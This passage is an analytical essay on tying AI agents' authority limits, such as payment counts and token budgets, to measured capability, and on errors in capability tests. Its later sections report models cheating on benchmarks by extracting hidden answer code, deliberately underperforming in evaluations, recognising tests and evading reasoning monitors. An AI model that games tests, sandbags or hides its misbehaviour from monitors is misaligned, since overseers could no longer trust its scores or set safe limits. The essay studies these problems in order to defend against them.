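An agent's authority can shrink even if the agent doesn't change. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that its owner tested in calm markets. Those tests no longer apply in a severe market disruption, so the software might lower the amount the agent may trade, require human approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. This scheme can therefore adjust numerical limits as well as access.

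It also deals with actions already under way. Each authorization carries a version number, which increases whenever the agent's authority changes. If an order with version 41 is still queued when the current version becomes 42, the software that executes orders rejects it. The supplier company would need something similar if it held payments for 48 hours, since a payment approved under the old limit could otherwise go out after the company had tightened that limit.

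Shajari tested the system only with simulated trading. The system also doesn't calculate how much authority a test result justifies. Deciding that is the difficult part of the rule, and the owner has to do it by supplying a policy that sets, for example, how many payments an agent with a certain score may make. The software also can't respond to changes it has no record of, so if a supplier updates a model without telling its customers, the old evidence will continue to count.

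The schemes differ in what they measure and in whether they change numerical limits on an agent's work:

| Scheme | What the limit depends on | What changes | Does it adjust budgets, step counts or amounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and Critical levels (OpenAI) | Capability in a few dangerous areas | Safeguards, monitoring and who has access | No |
| Allowed autonomy levels (Zheng and colleagues) | General capability, then risk | How much a person supervises and approves | No |
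| Agency ceilings (Boddy and Joseph) | Measured agency | How rigid, independent and persistent the agent is | No, although the ceiling is itself a number |
| Assurance-conditioned authorization (Shajari) | Evidence that applies now | Permissions, approvals and amounts | Yes, amounts such as trading limits |

None of the four ties a token budget or a step count to a measured time horizon.

### Whether authority should widen or narrow

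Some schemes give a machine more authority as it proves reliable, as people usually do with a colleague. In *ARC*, a preprint from the robotics company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) propose that a robot earn its autonomy for one type of task at one site. To work with conditional autonomy near people in an institution such as a care home, the robot would first need at least 400 supervised hours there, during which its behaviour required human intervention at most 0.25 times per 100 hours, or once in 400. If it later failed to maintain that standard, it would automatically drop a level.

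The proposal also limits the autonomy of robots whose software changes. A robot with fixed software could reach the second-highest level, but one that learns from a fleet of robots could normally reach only supervised autonomy, because its past record is weaker evidence of how it will behave.

Eide and Holt acknowledge that their figures are untested. Four hundred hours is too short to establish the rate they ask for. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a robot with no interventions in 400 hours could still need about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. It would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than 0.25 per 100 hours.

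They also write that more capable systems can do more harm without proper authorization, and would require more evidence for higher levels of autonomy. But they base the amount of evidence on the level of autonomy the operator wants, so a much more capable robot would need no more supervised hours than a weaker one to reach the same level. Their point about harm implies that the more capable robot should need more supervised hours, or have less authority until it completes them.

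The payments example shows how the two considerations combine. Suppose the older agent pursues a harmful aim in 1% of tasks and has to work out for itself how to achieve it. If it then loses 2% of the $50,000 ceiling, or $1,000, its expected loss is $10 per task. A stronger agent that pursues such an aim equally often but loses 90% of the ceiling, or $45,000, has an expected loss of $450 per task.

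To keep the expected loss at $10, the company can reduce the number of payments, n. Each payment can lose $1,000, so if the stronger agent still reaches 90% of the lower ceiling, the condition is

p × 0.9 × $1,000 × n ≤ $10

| Agent | Share of tasks with a harmful aim | Expected loss with 50 payments | Payments allowed for a $10 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 1% | $10 | 50 |
| Stronger | 1% | $450 | 1 |
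| Stronger | 0.1% | $45 | 11 |
| Stronger | 0.022% | $10 | 50 |

The stronger agent can do 45 times as much harm, so it has to act towards harmful aims 1/45 as often for the company to keep the old limit. That break-even rate is about 0.02%, or one task in 4,500. If the new agent's rate is higher, the company should tighten the limit, even if that rate is only a tenth of the old agent's. If it is lower, the company could loosen the limit.

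Counting accidents makes the result more favourable to the stronger agent. Suppose accidents cost an average of $20 per 50-payment task with the older agent and $2 with the stronger one, and that these costs are proportional to the number of payments. The older agent's total is then about $30. If the company targets the same total for the stronger agent, it can allow three payments at a rate of 1%, or 31 at a rate of 0.1%.

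If the company still has 50 suppliers to pay, it might run 50 tasks of one payment each. If each task still has a 1% chance of going wrong, its expected loss is $9, and the expected loss across all 50 is $450, the same as for the single large task. The smaller limit reduces the worst loss in any one task but not the expected total.

The result is different if the harmful aims come from the invoices. Suppose the risk is 1% because each of the 50 invoices has a 0.02% chance of containing a malicious instruction, and one such instruction is enough to corrupt all the payments in a task. If the agent handles each invoice as a separate task and remembers nothing between tasks, a bad invoice can corrupt only its own payment. The expected loss is then $0.18 per task, or $9 for all 50. A company should therefore find out where harmful aims come from before it decides how to divide the work. It should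 also set its target for a day or a month as well as for each task.

A target for the worst case leads to a different limit. If the company will not accept a loss above $5,000 in any task, it can allow five payments per task. This limit is the same for both agents and for any value of p, because five payments of $1,000 can't lose more than $5,000. A company that uses this target doesn't need an indexed limit for payments, but an agent with a good record doesn't get a higher limit either.

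Greater capability justifies tightening the limit on payments only up to a point. The stronger agent already causes 90% of the maximum possible loss, so a still more capable one could increase the loss by at most a ninth. After that, the limit depends almost entirely on how often the agent pursues harmful aims, and the case for widening its authority as it proves reliable becomes much stronger. Harm through email has no known maximum, so each new model could do more of it, and earlier models' good behaviour could never be enough to decide the limit.

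Even for payments, the company would need a long record to justify the old limit. To be 95% confident that the stronger agent acts towards a harmful aim in no more than one task in 4,500, it would have to observe about 13,500 tasks without a single case. At 100 tasks a day, that would take about four and a half months, and the company might well have installed another model by then. The rate could also rise when the company loosens the limit, because fraudsters have more reason to attack an agent that can send them $50,000 than one that can send them $1,000.

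## Whether capability can be measured well enough to set limits by it

If a test understates what an agent can do, a limit indexed to the result will be too loose, and the agent can do more harm than the company meant to accept. An overestimate makes the limit too tight, so the company loses useful work.

### The test budget

AISI put one model's 80% time horizon at about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million, although the model was equally skilled in both cases. AISI calculates the horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding where the curve falls to 80%. It counts an attempt that runs out of tokens as a failure. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget mostly removes successes on long tasks, and the curve falls to 80% at a shorter length.

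If a company sets its limits by the 40-minute figure but lets its agent use 50 million tokens, it underestimates the horizon sixfold and its limits are too loose. If it tests with 50 million tokens but runs the agent with 2.5 million, its limits are too tight. Companies that rely on published scores are more likely to make the first mistake. On TerminalBench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, AISI found that scores were still rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

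The error also grows from one model to the next. Recent horizons grew about 60% faster at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so each doubling at the smaller budget corresponds to roughly a threefold increase at the larger one (2^1.6 ≈ 3). A company that tested at the small budget and ran its agents at the large one would tighten its limits too little with each new model.

AISI has a reason to keep the small budget cap, because it found that without the cap, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate their horizons.

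### Tests without enough hard tasks

A test needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it fails to locate the model's horizon, as the journalist Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, so METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Of the 228 tasks in that collection, METR (2026) counted 31 that take a person eight hours or longer, and none took more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In November it released an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The notice therefore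 applies to the older collection, but the problem may return as models improve. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

If a model has solved nearly everything in a test, its score is only a lower bound, and a company that treats it as an exact value will set its limits too loose. The fitted curve can also overstate capability. METR's curve has a single steepness, so a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which tends to raise the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) and lower the 80% horizon. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and its 80% horizon almost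 doubled to over two hours. A company that set limits by the 50% horizon would therefore have given a looser limit to a model that had done strictly better.

Limits based on an 80% horizon, the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time, are also too loose for harms that need to succeed only once. An employer might want an agent that succeeds at least 80% of the time, but a company worried about fraud could find even a 5% chance of the fraud succeeding unacceptable. The choice of success rate can change the measured horizon a lot, and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

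The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on scoring. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
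|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these values robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. With α at 0.6, the budget formula given earlier would set a token budget about 200 times smaller for the highest value than for the lowest. It is also unclear which way of treating cheating suits a company that is setting limits. Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and makes sense as a measure of legitimate work. But finding a way round the rules of a test is a skill that could also help an agent get round a company's payment controls, so leaving it out could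 make the limits too loose. Counting cheating as success could make the limits too tight, because it treats the model as able to do more than 270 hours' worth of legitimate work, which it may be unable to do.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than single values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The budget formula uses only the ratio of two horizons, so an error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out.

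Equal ratios may still represent unequal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A company that used the first jump to decide how much to tighten its limits for a tenfold increase might tighten them too little after the second.

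### Changes between tests

A correct measurement can go out of date without a new release. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model. The newer checkpoint completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It finished the second, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Limits based on the earlier checkpoint would have been too loose for the newer one, although both had the same name.

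The problem is worse inside the companies that develop models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation published in November 2026, which found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A developer that tested every six months could have missed all three. METR also estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that relied on the earlier pace would have underestimated the growth between tests.

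A company that buys a model can often avoid this problem by staying on one fixed version and retesting before it changes.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform

A model can also affect its own score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the newer model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

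If a model deliberately underperforms, an indexed limit will be too loose. This is a particular concern with indexed limits because a low score leads to more freedom, which would give a model with a harmful aim of its own a reason to do badly. If a model recognises that it is being tested, the estimate of its propensity can be distorted in either direction, as the conflicting results for Astra showed, so the limit can be too loose or too tight.

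Better behaviour in tests can therefore mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR found Sol's cheating and concealment partly reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported this kind of behaviour. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### One score for many skills

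Many indexes combine different skills into one number. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. A company that set tighter limits on programming agents with higher overall scores would therefore give Fable the looser limit, even though it scored higher on software engineering.

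The differences between fields can be much larger. In January, METR (2026) wrote that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Limits based on a software horizon would have been far too tight for an agent that worked only through the screen. Success also varies within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November, estimates that agents at the company succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models.

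For the company that pays suppliers, the agent's relevant skills are planning a deception and writing a convincing email. A score on software tasks measures neither directly. There is evidence that larger models are only modestly more persuasive, so email limits based on such a score might be too tight. But they could be too loose for a model that had improved mainly at choosing whom to deceive.

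Benchmarks may also overstate how well agents do real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that extrapolations of METR's results greatly overstate how long a research task AI can complete in practice, partly because benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. If so, limits based on benchmarks are too tight for many kinds of harm. This applies less to theft or hacking, where the agent can often check whether it has succeeded, much as it can in a benchmark.

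### Better measurements

AISI recommends reporting a model's whole capability curve instead of one score. A company could then look up the horizon at the token budget it allows. For the model with horizons of 40 minutes and four hours, a straight line between the two points on logarithmic scales gives a horizon of about an hour and a half at 10 million tokens. This estimate is rough, but either published figure alone would be further off.

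A curve doesn't show how a model would perform beyond the largest budget tested. AISI is therefore working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. If they do, the score remains a lower bound. Such budgets could be very large. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs, and made progress that earlier models could not. A company that caps its agent at 10 million tokens doesn't need to know what the model could do with a billion, unless its agents can pool their work as OpenAI's did in July.

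The company can also skip the general index and rely on the direct test described earlier, in which it gives each new model a harmful aim under the company's own limits. This removes the mismatch between budgets and measures the skills that matter under those limits. The shortage of hard tasks also matters less, because the company doesn't need to know whether a model's horizon is 11 hours or 270 if it can observe how much money the model diverts in 50 payments. If the model takes the full $50,000, greater capability can't make that loss worse.

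The model may still hold back in such a test, and the result applies only to the limits tested. If the company later doubles the token budget, it has to test again.

### Safety margins

A safety margin can allow for growth between tests, which is a factor of 2^(t/d) when capability doubles every d months and the developer retests every t months. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software task AI can complete has doubled about every four months. With retests every six months, the factor is

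2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

A model with a horizon of two hours therefore needs limits that would be safe for a model with a horizon of about 5.7 hours. The table gives the factor for other intervals and rates of growth.

| Time between tests | Capability doubles every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
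| 12 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

The margin is only as reliable as the estimate of the doubling time, d. When AISI cut its estimate for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, the implied growth in capability over six months rose from a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. If a developer plans for capability to double every four months and it doubles every two, a six-month margin runs out in three months.

Testing more often reduces the margin needed, but METR says one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. If results arrive half a month after the model they describe, the six-month factor rises from 2.8 to about 3.1. The developer also has to allow for measurement error. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and are wider for recent models. Doubling the 2.8 to allow for this error gives about 5.7, so if a test measured a horizon of two hours,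 the limits would have to be safe for a horizon of more than 11 hours.

With α at 0.6, allowing for a factor of 2.8 in the horizon means cutting the token budget to less than a fifth, and allowing for a factor of 5.7 means cutting it to about an eighteenth. These limits would be too tight just after each test, when capability has grown little. Even then, a margin in capability does not guarantee an equal margin in harm. In the password example, an agent that could infer ten more bits went from almost never getting in to nearly always getting in.

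### Whether a crude fixed limit is better

Because capability measurements have so many sources of error, a company might do better with a simple limit that ignores capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way temperature has degrees Celsius. If he is right, a formula that turns a score into an exact budget is more precise than the score justifies.

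Suppose the supplier company's agent pursues a harmful aim in 1% of tasks. A test indicates that it can reach only 2% of the harm ceiling in those tasks, so the company allows 50 payments per task and expects to lose $10 per task. If the agent was holding back on the test and can reach 90%, the expected loss is $450. The company could instead ignore the test, allow the agent only five payments, and have a clerk make the other 45 for $30 of staff time. It would then expect to lose $1 to the agent if the test was right and $45 if it was wrong.

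Relying on the test saves $30 but adds $9 to the expected loss if the test is right and $405 if it is badly wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of the latter is below about 5%. A company could hardly be that confident in a measure like Sol's time horizon, though it might be if it had tested the model directly on its own payment system.

The crude limit works well here because the worst loss from five payments is known and a clerk can do the rest of the work cheaply. Email has no known worst loss, so a company that allows 20 emails a day because the older model did no harm with 20 is still judging capability, and a fixed limit doesn't prompt it to revisit that judgment. AISI made a similar mistake when it kept giving newer models internet access that it had judged acceptable for earlier ones. Even a rough capability index can prompt a review when a much stronger model arrives.

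A company can also calculate both a fixed limit and one based on the capability index, then apply the tighter of the two. An error in the index can then prevent useful work, but it can't loosen the limit beyond the fixed one. The fixed limit guarantees a maximum loss for payments however wrong the index is, but it guarantees much less for email, so the company has more reason there to repeat its tests whenever the model changes.
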